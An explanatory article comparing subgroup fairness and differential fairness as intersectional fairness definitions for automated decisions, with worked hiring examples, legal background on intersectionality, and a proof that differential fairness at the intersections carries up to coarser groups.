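# Subgroup fairness and differential fairness: which one protects broader groups automatically

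## Protected groups, their intersections and the checks that miss them

Subgroup fairness and differential fairness are mathematical definitions of how an automated decision system can treat people fairly when several characteristics, such as sex and race, matter at once. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) proposed subgroup fairness, and *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposed differential fairness. Both are forms of group fairness, which compares statistics of whole groups, such as the share of applicants a bank's model approves, rather than whether two similar people get the same answer. These definitions are needed because a system can treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, and still treat Black women badly.

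### Attributes, cells and selection rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or nationality, that a law or policy forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. The examples below use two attributes, sex (women and men) and race (Black and white). Real data usually have more attributes and more values for each.

A cell is an intersection that fixes the value of every protected attribute. If sex and race have two values each, there are four cells: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A coarser group fixes only some of the attributes. Women and Black people are both coarser groups, each made up of two cells. Research papers often use the terms "bottom-level group" for a cell and "higher-level group" for a coarser group.

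The broadest term is a union of cells, which is any set of cells taken together. Every coarser group is a union of cells. Black men and white women together also form one, although no list of attribute values describes that set.

Whether a group counts as a cell depends on which attributes an auditor records, and how finely. If the auditor adds nationality to the data, Black women become a coarser group, with one cell for each nationality. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that some methods reduce ethnicity to Caucasian and non-Caucasian. Hispanic, Asian and African-American people then share one value, so no check on the resulting cells can find a difference between them.

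The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive a favourable outcome, such as a job, a loan or a university place. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies give an example in *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, their questions and answers on the hiring guidelines they adopted in 1978. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants, giving selection rates of 60% and 30%. A system satisfies statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, if all the groups being compared have the same selection rate.

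### Equal on each attribute, unequal in every cell

The simplest check takes one attribute at a time. An auditor compares women with men, then Black people with white people, but doesn't check combinations of sex and race. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls what this check measures marginal fairness, because the figures appear in the margins of a table.

Kearns and colleagues give an example in which the check fails completely. Half the population is Black and half white, half are men and half women, and the two attributes are independent, so each cell holds a quarter of the population. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes, here "accept" and "reject") accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. The selection rates are then:

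| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the table, the acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) note in *Differential Fairness* that Dwork and co-authors had already used the term "subset targeting" for the problem in a critique of demographic parity.

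Equal acceptance rates by sex and by race can coexist with very unequal rates for their intersections. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 250 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system accepts 125 from each group. If it instead accepts n more Black men and n more white women, and n fewer Black women and n fewer white men, the number of accepted men stays the same, because the extra Black men replace white men. The same holds for women, for Black people and for white people, so any n from 0 to 125 produces the same four marginal rates. At n = 0 all four groups have equal acceptance rates, and at n = 125 the system accepts every Black man and white woman and no one else, as in the example above. The groups can differ in size, as long as the two that gain still have rejected applicants to accept and the two that lose still have accepted applicants to reject.

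If a group's acceptance rate is 0% or 100%, every subgroup within it has the same rate. For example, a system that accepts every woman accepts every Black woman. Between those extremes, acceptance rates can be equal across sexes and equal across races whether the rates for intersectional groups, such as Black women and white men, are equal or very unequal.

*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) gives two conditions under which the single-attribute figures are enough to bound the differences between cells. The protected attributes must be independent of one another in the population, and also among the people who receive each outcome. The largest ratio between two cells' chances of an outcome is then at most the product of the largest ratios for each attribute alone. For example, if the chances differ by a factor of at most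 1.2 between the sexes and at most 1.3 between races, no two cells differ by a factor of more than 1.56.

The gerrymandering example meets the first condition, since sex and race are independent in the population, but violates the second, since every accepted man is Black and every accepted woman is white. Molina and Loiseau describe the two conditions as too strong to expect in practice. To rely on them, an auditor would also have to test the second one by looking at how the attributes combine among the people accepted, so the auditor might as well check the cells directly.

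The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data. Lee and colleagues found a related failure in the COMPAS dataset, which concerns predictions of whether criminal defendants will reoffend. When they trained a model to equalise its average predictions between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants only, the gap between those two groups shrank, but differences remained between the sexes and among the ethnic groups inside "non-Caucasian". Average predictions became similar across the combinations of sex and ethnicity only when they trained the model to equalise them across all the protected attributes together.

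### The same gap in law

The concern with intersections comes from legal scholarship. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) argued that anti-discrimination law, feminist theory and antiracist politics each treated race and sex separately and so overlooked Black women. She used the term "intersectionality" for the combined effect of racism and sexism, which is greater than their sum.

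In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, one of the cases Crenshaw discusses, the court tested for discrimination much like a single-attribute check does. Five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. Because the company had hired women before 1964, all of them white, the court found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against the same employer. Other courts have decided differently, and Crenshaw cites a 1980 appeal ruling that the law protects Black women as a distinct group.

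The federal hiring guidelines took a similar position. In answer to a question, the agencies said that employers must compare men with women and Black with white applicants, but need not compare the four combinations of race and sex. They reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That is a guess about typical hiring procedures and may often be right, but the gerrymandering example shows that a procedure can treat each race and sex equally overall and still disadvantage a subgroup. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model trained on past decisions will behave like a typical procedure. The agencies did add that EEOC rules require employers to keep records, and that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

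This guidance may not last. In July 2026 the National Law Review described an EEOC plan to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. The EEOC said in its summary of the plan that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review.

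### From cells back to coarser groups

Suppose an auditor checks every intersection, such as Black women, and all of them pass. The auditor still needs to know whether broader groups, such as women and Black people, pass as well, because laws and policies name those groups. Foulds and colleagues say a definition of fairness should protect every intersection and also every group defined by a single attribute, and they list these as separate requirements.

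Every answer to the question relies on the fact that a group's selection rate is the average of its cells' selection rates, weighted by the cells' sizes.

The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose a group consists of m cells, with n₁, n₂, …, nₘ members and selection rates r₁, r₂, …, rₘ. The first cell contributes n₁r₁ accepted people, the second n₂r₂, and so on. Nobody belongs to two cells, so the group's selection rate is

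(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₘrₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

Suppose 100 Black women and 300 white women apply for a job, and the employer accepts 30% of the Black women and 50% of the white women. The employer then accepts 30 + 150 = 180 of the 400 women, or 45%. This is higher than 40%, the plain average of the two rates, because most of the women are white. If 300 Black women and 100 white women had applied instead, the same two rates would give 90 + 50 = 140 acceptances, or 35%. The rate for women would have dropped by ten percentage points even though the employer treated each group the same as before.

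A weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged, so the rate for women in this example stays between 30% and 50%, whatever the sizes of the cells. The same argument applies to every union of cells, including those that aren't natural categories, such as Black men together with white women.

Exact equality is therefore the easy case, because if every cell has a selection rate of 40%, so does every group built from those cells. More generally, Lee and colleagues state that if a model's predictions are statistically independent of all the protected attributes jointly, they are also independent of each attribute alone and of every smaller combination. In *Intersectional Fairness*, Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023) picture the groups in levels, with the cells at the bottom and the whole population at the top, where fairness at one level carries up to broader groups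 but not down to narrower ones.

Real systems almost never reach exact equality, so a usable definition has to allow some difference between groups and set a numerical limit on it. An auditor needs to know whether a limit that holds for all the cells also holds, unchanged, for the coarser groups. It does under differential fairness, which has what Islam and colleagues call the intersectionality property, but not under subgroup fairness.

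### How many groups there are to check

In *DeGraffenreid*, the court worried that recognising Black women as a class would let protected classes multiply by "permutation and combination". Combining protected attributes does multiply the number of groups, and that number can be calculated exactly.

With p protected attributes of K values each, there are K^p cells. If we also count the coarser groups, each attribute has K + 1 possibilities, because a group either fixes it at one of the K values or leaves it open. That gives (K + 1)^p combinations. One of them leaves every attribute open and describes the whole population, so there are (K + 1)^p − 1 groups to check.

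For two attributes with two values each, the formula gives 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 groups: the four cells plus women, men, Black people and white people. Islam and colleagues reach the same total by adding up the groups that fix one attribute, those that fix two, and so on. Filippi and colleagues count 3^p groups for p attributes with two values each because they include the whole population.

| Attributes with two values each | Cells | Cells and coarser groups |
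|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 |

If checking the cells is enough, an auditor with ten binary attributes has 1,024 groups to examine instead of 59,048, a reduction of more than 98%. The reduction is smaller when there are few attributes with many values. For example, three attributes with five values each give 125 cells out of 215 groups.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which row of the table is realistic. Islam and colleagues expect between four and about 32 cells in most applications of their definition, and point to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which names five attributes (race, color, religion, sex and national origin). Molina and Loiseau put the typical number of attributes on which discrimination is prohibited at 10 to 20. Twenty attributes with two values each produce over a million cells and almost 3.5 billion groups, and most datasets would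 leave many of the cells empty. Kearns and colleagues cite a private rule, Facebook's hate-speech policy, which as reported in 2017 protected any combination of values from a list of about eight attributes. Even with only two values each, eight attributes produce 256 cells and 6,560 groups.

Arbitrary unions of cells are far more numerous still. Four cells already form 15 different unions, and 32 cells form more than four billion.

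Filippi and colleagues use the counting rule above to obtain every group's selection rate with little computation. One pass through the data counts the members and successes in each cell, and adding these counts gives the figures for all the broader groups. Using the figures is a larger burden for an organisation than computing them, because each group that needs its own check adds a constraint for the engineers who train the system and another estimate that can be wrong by chance.

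## The two definitions, computed on one example

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which of 1,000 applicants to interview. The applicants belong to four cells of very different sizes:

| Cell | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 450 | 261 | 58% |
| White women | 400 | 184 | 46% |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 515 | 51.5% |

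The employer selects Black women far less often than anyone else. Subgroup fairness and differential fairness each reduce a table like this to a single number, which is 0 if every cell has the same selection rate. On these data, the number for subgroup fairness looks small and the number for differential fairness looks large.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues define subgroup fairness for decisions with two possible outcomes, acceptance and rejection. In the statistical-parity form of their definition, a system is fair at level γ (gamma) if every group g on a list G meets the condition

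Pr(g) × |Pr(accept) − Pr(accept | g)| ≤ γ.

Pr(g), the size weight, is the group's share of the population. Pr(accept) is the selection rate of the whole population, and Pr(accept | g) is the selection rate within the group. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, favouring the group counts the same as disfavouring it. γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ is a stricter limit.

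For the four cells in the example, the calculation is:

| Cell | Selection rate minus 51.5% | Size weight | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +6.5 points | 0.45 | 0.029 |
| White women | −5.5 points | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Black men | +8.5 points | 0.10 | 0.0085 |
| Black women | −31.5 points | 0.05 | 0.016 |

All four cells pass at γ = 0.03. The white men's cell is closest to the limit, although Black women's selection rate is almost five times as far from the average as white men's.

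The size-weighted gap is easier to understand as a number of people. At the overall selection rate of 51.5%, the employer would have chosen 25.75 of the 50 Black women. It chose 10, which is 15.75 too few, and dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives a gap of about 0.016. It chose 29.25 more white men than the overall rate would give. A limit of γ = 0.03 therefore allows each group up to 30 selections too many or too few, whether the group has 50 members or 450.

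This means that some groups are too small for a shortfall in selections to violate subgroup fairness. Black women's proportional share is only about 26 selections, so they can't be 30 short. Kearns and colleagues intended something like this. Their definition lets an auditor ignore a group that makes up only a small part of the population, because a small sample gives an unreliable estimate of the group's rate. A single number, γ, controls both how small a group the auditor may ignore and how far a larger group's rate may differ from the average.

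The auditor chooses the list G, so a reported γ means little unless the auditor also reports the list. The calculation above uses the four cells, but an auditor could list only women and men, or add unions of cells, such as Black men together with white women. In one experiment, Kearns and colleagues included every group that could be defined by a cut-off on a weighted score of 18 protected attributes. An auditor can't list every conceivable set of people, because one such set is the people the classifier gets wrong, and any imperfect classifier is unfair to them.

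The definition also has a false-positive form, which considers only people the system should have rejected, such as borrowers who would not repay a loan. It compares the share of these people wrongly accepted in each group with the share wrongly accepted overall, and weights the difference by the fraction of the population who are in the group and should have been rejected. An auditor needs the correct decisions to use this form, and the example doesn't include them.

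### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues compare the cells with one another instead of with the population, and they use ratios instead of differences. A system is differentially fair at level ε (epsilon) if, for every outcome y and every two cells s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(y | s) / Pr(y | t) ≤ e^ε.

Pr(y | s) is the probability that a member of cell s receives outcome y, and e is the constant 2.718…. The left-hand limit is the reciprocal of the right-hand one, so it is the same condition with the two cells swapped. An ε of 0 means that every cell has the same probability of every outcome. An ε of 0.10 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to about 1.11, and an ε of 2.30 allows a factor of up to about ten. The definition excludes cells with no members.

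The full definition requires the condition to hold for every distribution in a set Θ (theta), which contains the populations the applicants might plausibly come from. Foulds and colleagues usually assume a single distribution, and the example uses one too.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* describes the same condition as a limit of ε on the logarithm of the ratio. For each outcome, we can divide the highest probability in any cell by the lowest and take the natural logarithm. The largest result is the system's ε.

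| Outcome | Highest probability | Lowest probability | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Black men, 60% | Black women, 20% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Rejected | Black women, 80% | Black men, 40% | 2 | 0.69 |

The employer's model therefore has ε = ln 3 = 1.10, because it selects Black men at three times the rate of Black women.

#### Why ratios

A difference of ten percentage points can be large or small depending on the rates. If an employer interviews 15% of one group and 5% of another, members of the first group are three times as likely to get an interview. If the rates are 60% and 50%, they are only 1.2 times as likely. Subgroup fairness gives the same result in both cases if the group sizes are the same, but ε is 1.10 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

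Islam and colleagues also show that bounding the ratios between cells' outcome probabilities limits how much better off one cell can be than another. Suppose each outcome has a value of zero or more to the person who receives it. A cell's expected benefit is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. Each probability is at most e^ε times the corresponding probability in any other cell, so the expected benefit is also at most e^ε times the other cell's. If an interview is worth 1 and a rejection 0, Black men in the example have an expected benefit of 0.6 and Black women 0.2, a ratio of three, which is the most that ε = ln 3 allows. The limit holds for any nonnegative values assigned to the outcomes.

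The definition takes its form from differential privacy, which requires that replacing one person's record in a database change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Foulds and colleagues compare two cells instead of two databases that differ in one record. If ε is small, someone who learns only an applicant's outcome still can't learn much about their race or sex. In the example, Black men outnumber Black women by two to one among all applicants and by six to one among those selected, so learning that a Black applicant was selected triples the odds that the applicant is a man. Differential privacy requires a system to add randomness, but a system with a fixed cut-off can be differentially fair because the probabilities also reflect the variation between applicants.

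#### Why rejections count too

With two outcomes, a ten-point difference in selection rates is also a ten-point difference in rejection rates, so subgroup fairness doesn't need a separate check for rejections. Ratios, however, can differ between the two outcomes. If an employer selects 90% of one group and 80% of another, the selection rates differ by a factor of only 1.125, but the second group's rejection rate is twice the first's.

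Islam and colleagues give a hiring example in which the rejection rates determine ε. An employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. The applicants come from two groups whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 10 and 12. The employer hires about 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of about three. It rejects about 69% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of about ten, which gives ε = 2.337.

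Counting every outcome lets the definition handle decisions with more than two outcomes, and nobody has to decide which ones are favourable. But it also means ε can be large when almost everyone gets the same result. If a system accepts 99.9% of one group and 99% of another, the rejection rates differ by a factor of ten. That matters a great deal if rejection means staying in jail before trial, but much less if it means missing a discount.

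### The link to the 80% rule

Differential fairness extends the 80% rule, a US guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group.

If the lowest rate is exactly four fifths of the highest, the highest is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the lowest, and ln 1.25 = 0.223. An ε of 0.223 is therefore the 80% rule applied to cells, as long as the auditor considers only the favourable outcome. In the example, the highest rate is 60%, so the cut-off is 48%. White women, at 46%, are just below it, and Black women, at 20%, are far below it. Both cells simply fail the 80% rule, whereas ε measures how large the worst disparity is.

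An ε of 0.223 is stricter than the 80% rule if the auditor also considers rejections. An employer that selects 90% of one group and 80% of another passes the 80% rule, because the second rate is 0.89 times the first. But its ε is 0.69, the natural log of 2, because it rejects the second group at twice the rate of the first.

### How group size affects each figure

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the effect of the size weight with a system that gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. They keep these rates fixed and vary the size of the minority. Working through their example gives these figures:

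| Minority's share of the population | Smallest γ at which the system passes | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |
| 5% | 0.033 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 30% | 0.147 | 2.08 |

The system treats the minority equally badly in every row. Under subgroup fairness, it counts as nearly five times as fair when the minority is 1% of the population as when it is 5%. Its ε under differential fairness is always ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

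The same thing happens with real data. Foulds and colleagues computed both figures for each group in the COMPAS data on reoffending. Only large groups had high size-weighted gaps, so minority groups could not influence the overall γ, but groups of various sizes had high values of ε.

In the hiring example, suppose the employer rejects all 50 Black women and gives their ten interviews to white women. The overall selection rate stays at 51.5%, and Black women's size-weighted gap rises from 0.016 to 0.026. Every cell still passes subgroup fairness at γ = 0.03, and white men still have the largest gap. But no finite ε satisfies differential fairness, because Black women's selection rate is now zero, which makes the ratio of Black men's rate to theirs infinite.

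But ε can stay the same when many people are harmed. If the employer in the original example selects 100 white women instead of 184, their rate falls from 46% to 25%. Eighty-four women lose an interview, but ε stays at 1.10 because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates, and 25% lies between them. The subgroup fairness measure does change. The overall rate falls to 43.1%, and white women's size-weighted gap rises from 0.022 to 0.072, more than twice the limit.

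The choice between the two figures therefore depends partly on whether the number of people a system disadvantages matters more than how badly it treats the worst-off cell. Islam and colleagues note that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, could defend the size weight because reducing unfairness for a large group helps more people. But they object that maximising the total can still leave many people badly off.

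Because ε ignores group size, it can also depend on very few decisions. If the employer had selected 11 Black women instead of 10, ε would have been 1.00 instead of 1.10. Neither definition tests whether a gap could be due to chance. The 80% rule has the same weakness, according to *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026).

### Five criteria for an intersectional definition

Foulds and colleagues argue that an intersectional definition of fairness should meet five criteria:

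- A: It should consider several protected attributes.
- B: It should protect every intersection of their values, such as Black women.
- C: It should also protect groups that share a single value, such as women.
- D: It should protect minority groups, who often face particular discrimination.
- E: It should correct systematic differences between groups that result from structural oppression, instead of making them part of the system.

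In their assessment, subgroup fairness meets A and E, and it meets B and C if the auditor lists all the relevant groups. It fails D because of the size weight. Differential fairness meets all five, and it meets C without any extra checks.

The same researchers wrote the definition and the criteria, so it isn't surprising that the definition meets them, and the criteria alone don't favour it over every alternative. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that subgroup fairness would meet D if it dropped the size weight, although it would lose the weight's statistical guarantees. Without the weight, the largest gap in the hiring example would be Black women's, at 0.315. The case for ratios rests on their other advantages, such as the link to the 80% rule and the limit on differences in benefit.

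Criterion E is the most contentious. Many fairness definitions assume that differences in merit or risk between groups are legitimate, a principle called infra-marginality. On this view, the employer may have done nothing wrong if the Black women who applied had less relevant experience. Foulds and colleagues reply that such differences often result from poverty, racism and other unfair conditions, so a model that accurately predicts performance can still pass on the unfairness. Neither γ in its statistical-parity form nor ε depends on qualifications, so an auditor who accepts infra-marginality would need other evidence before calling the employer's model unfair.

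For people who take that view, Foulds and colleagues propose a more conservative measure, bias amplification, which subtracts the ε of the original data from the ε of the model. If the employer's past decisions had an ε of 0.90, the model's ε of 1.10 would give a bias amplification of 0.20. This measure relaxes criterion E because it does not count the disparity already in the data.

Kong argued that definitions based on equal rates put too little emphasis on structural oppression and may not go far enough to correct it. Islam and colleagues broadly agree, but defend equal rates as a starting point that suits many applications.

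## Why differential fairness at the intersections protects coarser groups

If an employer keeps ε below some limit for the four combinations of race and sex, the same limit holds between women and men, and between Black and white people, so the employer doesn't need to check those groups separately. Foulds and colleagues proved this when they introduced differential fairness, and Islam and colleagues give the same theorem and proof. Both call it the intersectionality property.

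The theorem is that if a system is differentially fair at level ε for the groups formed by combining a set of protected attributes, it is also differentially fair at level ε for the groups formed from any subset of those attributes. For example, a loan system with an ε of 0.2 for combinations of gender, race and nationality has an ε of at most 0.2 for gender alone and for gender combined with nationality.

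### The proof

Take one outcome, such as selection. Let M be its highest probability in any cell and m its lowest.

**Step 1: only the two extreme cells matter.** Since ε limits the logarithm of every ratio between two cells, and M/m is the largest of these ratios, a system is differentially fair at level ε exactly when, for every outcome,

ln(M/m) = ln M − ln m ≤ ε.

**Step 2.** A coarser group's probability of any outcome, including rejection, is a weighted average of its cells' probabilities, just as with selection rates. Each cell's weight is its share of the group, so the weights add up to 1.

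**Step 3: an average can't leave the range of the numbers it averages.** Call the weights w₁, …, wₖ and the cells' probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. Every p is at most M, so putting M in place of each one can only raise the total:

w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ w₁M + … + wₖM = M.

Putting m in place of each p can only lower the total, so the average is at least m.

**Step 4: The ratio between coarser groups is no larger.** Every coarser group's probability lies between m and M, so the highest divided by the lowest is at most M/m, which is at most e^ε. The same argument applies to each outcome and, if the auditor considers several possible populations, to each population, which completes the proof.

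The weights drop out in step 3, so the result doesn't depend on how large the cells are. If the mix of applicants changes next year but each cell's selection rate stays the same, the limit still holds for the coarser groups.

### The hiring example

Adding up the applicants and selections in the hiring example gives the rates for the coarser groups:

| Groups compared | Selection rates | ε | Outcome with the largest ratio |
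|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 20% to 60% | 1.10 | Selection |
| Sex | Men 58.4%, women 43.1% | 0.312 | Rejection |
| Race | White 52.4%, Black 46.7% | 0.115 | Selection |

For sex, the employer rejects 56.9% of women and 41.6% of men. The ratio is 1.37, and its natural log is about 0.312. Both coarser figures are below 1.10, as the theorem requires.

By the theorem, the ε for sex can't exceed the ε for the cells, so an auditor who knows only that the ε for sex is 0.312 can conclude that the ε for the cells is at least 0.312. A check on one attribute can therefore prove that the cells exceed a limit on ε, but not that they stay within it.

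The proof treats each outcome separately, so it also covers the 80% rule, which applies only to the favourable outcome. If every cell's selection rate is at least four fifths of the highest cell's, then the rule also holds between women and men and between Black and white people.

### Any union of cells

The published theorem covers groups that share values of some of the attributes, such as women or Black people. But the proof requires only that a group consist of whole cells, so it applies to every union of cells.

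In the hiring example, the employer selects 244 of the 500 applicants who are Black men or white women (48.8%) and 271 of the other 500 (54.2%). The ε between these two groups is 0.11, again far below 1.10.

The two groups can overlap or come from different attributes. An auditor can compare women with Black people, although Black women belong to both groups, or women with all applicants. Both groups' probabilities still lie between m and M, so no comparison between unions of the four cells can give an ε above 1.10.

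*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) uses a similar averaging argument for any group defined only by the protected attributes, including every union of cells. It compares each group with the whole population instead of with another group, and its result applies to a family of fairness measures.

### When the gap changes direction

Combining groups can reverse a difference between them, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Foulds and colleagues illustrate it with university admissions, using figures they adapted from a well-known medical example about kidney stone treatments:

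| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

Within each race, the university admits a larger share of gender A's applicants, but overall it admits a larger share of gender B's. The overall result reverses because about three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates, while about three quarters of gender B's belong to race 1.

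The reversal doesn't affect the theorem. Gender A's overall rate must lie between 73.0% and 93.1%, and gender B's must lie between 68.8% and 86.7%. These ranges overlap, so either gender can have the higher overall rate, but both rates must stay between 68.8% and 93.1%, the lowest and highest rates among the four cells.

In this example, the rejection rates determine every ε:

| Groups compared | Lowest rejection rate | Highest rejection rate | ε |
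|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 6.9% | 31.3% | 1.511 |
| Gender | 17.4% | 22.0% | 0.233 |
| Race | 11.8% | 28.0% | 0.867 |

The guarantee depends on comparing every cell with every other cell. Comparing the genders only within each race would not be enough. For the same reason, a second theorem that Foulds and colleagues and Islam and colleagues both state is false. It concerns confounders, which are other factors that could explain a difference between groups, such as the department a student applies to. If the theorem were true, a university that is differentially fair at level ε within every department would also be differentially fair at level ε overall.

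The admissions figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the two rows are departments instead of races, with the same numbers of applicants. The first department admits 90% of each gender and the second admits 70% of each, so ε is 0 within each department. But most of gender A applies to the second department, so the university admits 75.0% of gender A and 85.4% of gender B, and its overall ε for gender is 0.54. The published proof goes wrong by dividing each department's term in two sums by that department's own rate, which changes the ratio between the sums.

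The intersectionality property still holds here if the auditor treats department as another attribute. The four cells of gender and department then have rejection rates of 10% or 30%, so their ε is ln 3, or 1.10, which is above 0.54.

### Narrowing at every level

Filippi and colleagues prove a parallel result about how the lowest and highest selection rates change from one level to the next. Level 0 contains the cells, level 1 contains the groups that leave one attribute open, and so on up to the whole population. At each step up, the lowest rate rises or stays the same, and the highest rate falls or stays the same.

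The proof also uses averages. Any group above level 0 splits into two groups on the level below. For example, women split into Black women and white women. The larger group's rate lies between the rates of the two smaller groups, so it can't be lower than the lowest rate on that level or higher than the highest.

In the hiring example, the levels are:

| Level | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Lowest divided by highest | Difference |
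|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: cells | 20.0% | 60.0% | 0.33 | 40.0 points |
| 1: one attribute | 43.1% | 58.4% | 0.74 | 15.3 points |
| 2: all applicants | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1 | 0 points |

The worst ratio and the worst difference therefore both improve or stay the same at each coarser level. Differential fairness uses ratios, but an auditor who instead limits the difference between the highest and lowest cells gets the same kind of guarantee for coarser groups.

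Filippi and colleagues also examined Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They used four attributes with two values each: sex, race, age and marital status. The highest and lowest rates moved closer together at each coarser level, as they must, but more slowly than in artificial data where every cell had the same true probability of success. The differences between cells in the artificial data came only from chance, and such differences quickly average out in larger groups. The slower narrowing in Adult is a sign of real differences between its cells.

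### The property in four datasets

Islam and colleagues computed ε for different sets of attributes in four datasets. Besides COMPAS and Adult, they used HHP, which contains health records of about 171,000 patients, and HMDA, which contains about 2.3 million US mortgage applications.

| Dataset | Attributes that define the cells | ε for the cells | ε for each attribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race, gender | 1.32 | Race 0.10, gender 0.93 |
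| Adult | Race, gender, nationality | 1.98 | Nationality 0.22, race 0.92, gender 1.03 |
| HHP | Gender, age | 2.25 | Gender 0.05, age 2.07 |
| HMDA | Race, gender, ethnicity | 0.85 | Gender 0.17, ethnicity 0.18, race 0.61 |

No single attribute has a higher ε than the cells. Pairs of attributes in Adult and HMDA have values between those of the single attributes and the cells. In Adult, for example, race and gender together have an ε of 1.75. Since the theorem is proven, these results mainly confirm that the calculations are right, but they also show roughly how far apart the values can be in practice.

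Adding an attribute can raise ε or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. In the Adult dataset, adding nationality to race and gender raises ε from 1.75 to 1.98. An organisation could therefore report a lower ε just by recording fewer attributes, so two values of ε are comparable only if they cover the same attributes.

### Limits of the theorem

The ε for the cells is an upper bound on the ε for the coarser groups, but it can be much higher than their actual ε. In HHP, the cells' ε of 2.25 would allow one gender's probability of an outcome to be up to 9.5 times the other's, but the actual ratio is only 1.05. For age, the bound is much closer to the actual figure.

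The sizes of the cells determine how close a coarser group comes to the ceiling. Suppose the women in the hiring example were 400 Black women and 50 white women, with the same selection rates as before. The rate for all women would drop from 43.1% to 22.9%, and the ε for sex would rise from 0.312 to 0.94, while the ε for the cells would stay at 1.10. If every applicant were Black, the ε for sex would be exactly 1.10, so nobody can prove a lower ceiling without knowing the cell sizes.

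The bound can also be infinite while ε for the coarser groups is small. If the employer gives the Black women's ten interviews to white women, the intersectional groups have no finite ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The ε for sex is still 0.312 because the employer selects as many women as before.

#### No guarantee for finer groups

A low ε for coarser groups doesn't limit the ε for the cells. In the gerrymandering example, where the classifier accepts only Black men and white women, ε is 0 for both sex and race but infinite for the cells.

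Yang and colleagues give a less extreme example with three attributes. Each attribute has two values and the eight cells are the same size. Their classifier produces these rates:

| Groups compared | Selection rates | ε |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 50% for every group | 0 |
| Two attributes at a time | 48% or 52% | 0.08 |
| All three attributes | 38.4% to 65.6% | 0.58 |

An auditor who checked every attribute and every pair of attributes would find almost nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues were looking for the most accurate classifier with equal selection rates on each attribute separately, not trying to hide unfairness. Its error was 0.10, compared with 0.148 for the best classifier with equal rates in all eight cells. A developer who trains for accuracy and checks only single attributes may therefore end up with unequal rates across the cells without intending to.

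Under the two independence conditions that Molina and Loiseau give, the ε for the cells is at most the sum of the ε values for the single attributes. It is unsafe to assume that these conditions hold, because in two of the four datasets in the table, the ε for the cells exceeds that sum, so the conditions can't both hold. In COMPAS, the values for race and gender add up to 1.03, but the cells have an ε of 1.32. In HHP, the sum is 2.12 and the cells have an ε of 2.25.

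#### Attributes and cells that the auditor leaves out

The theorem covers only the attributes that define the cells. The hiring example doesn't include age. All 515 selected applicants could be under 40 and all 485 rejected applicants could be 40 or older without changing any figure for race and sex, so the ε for the cells would still be 1.10.

Merging values limits the guarantee in a similar way. Islam and colleagues combined "Asian" and "Native American" with "other" in the COMPAS data, so their ε covers the combined category but not each group within it.

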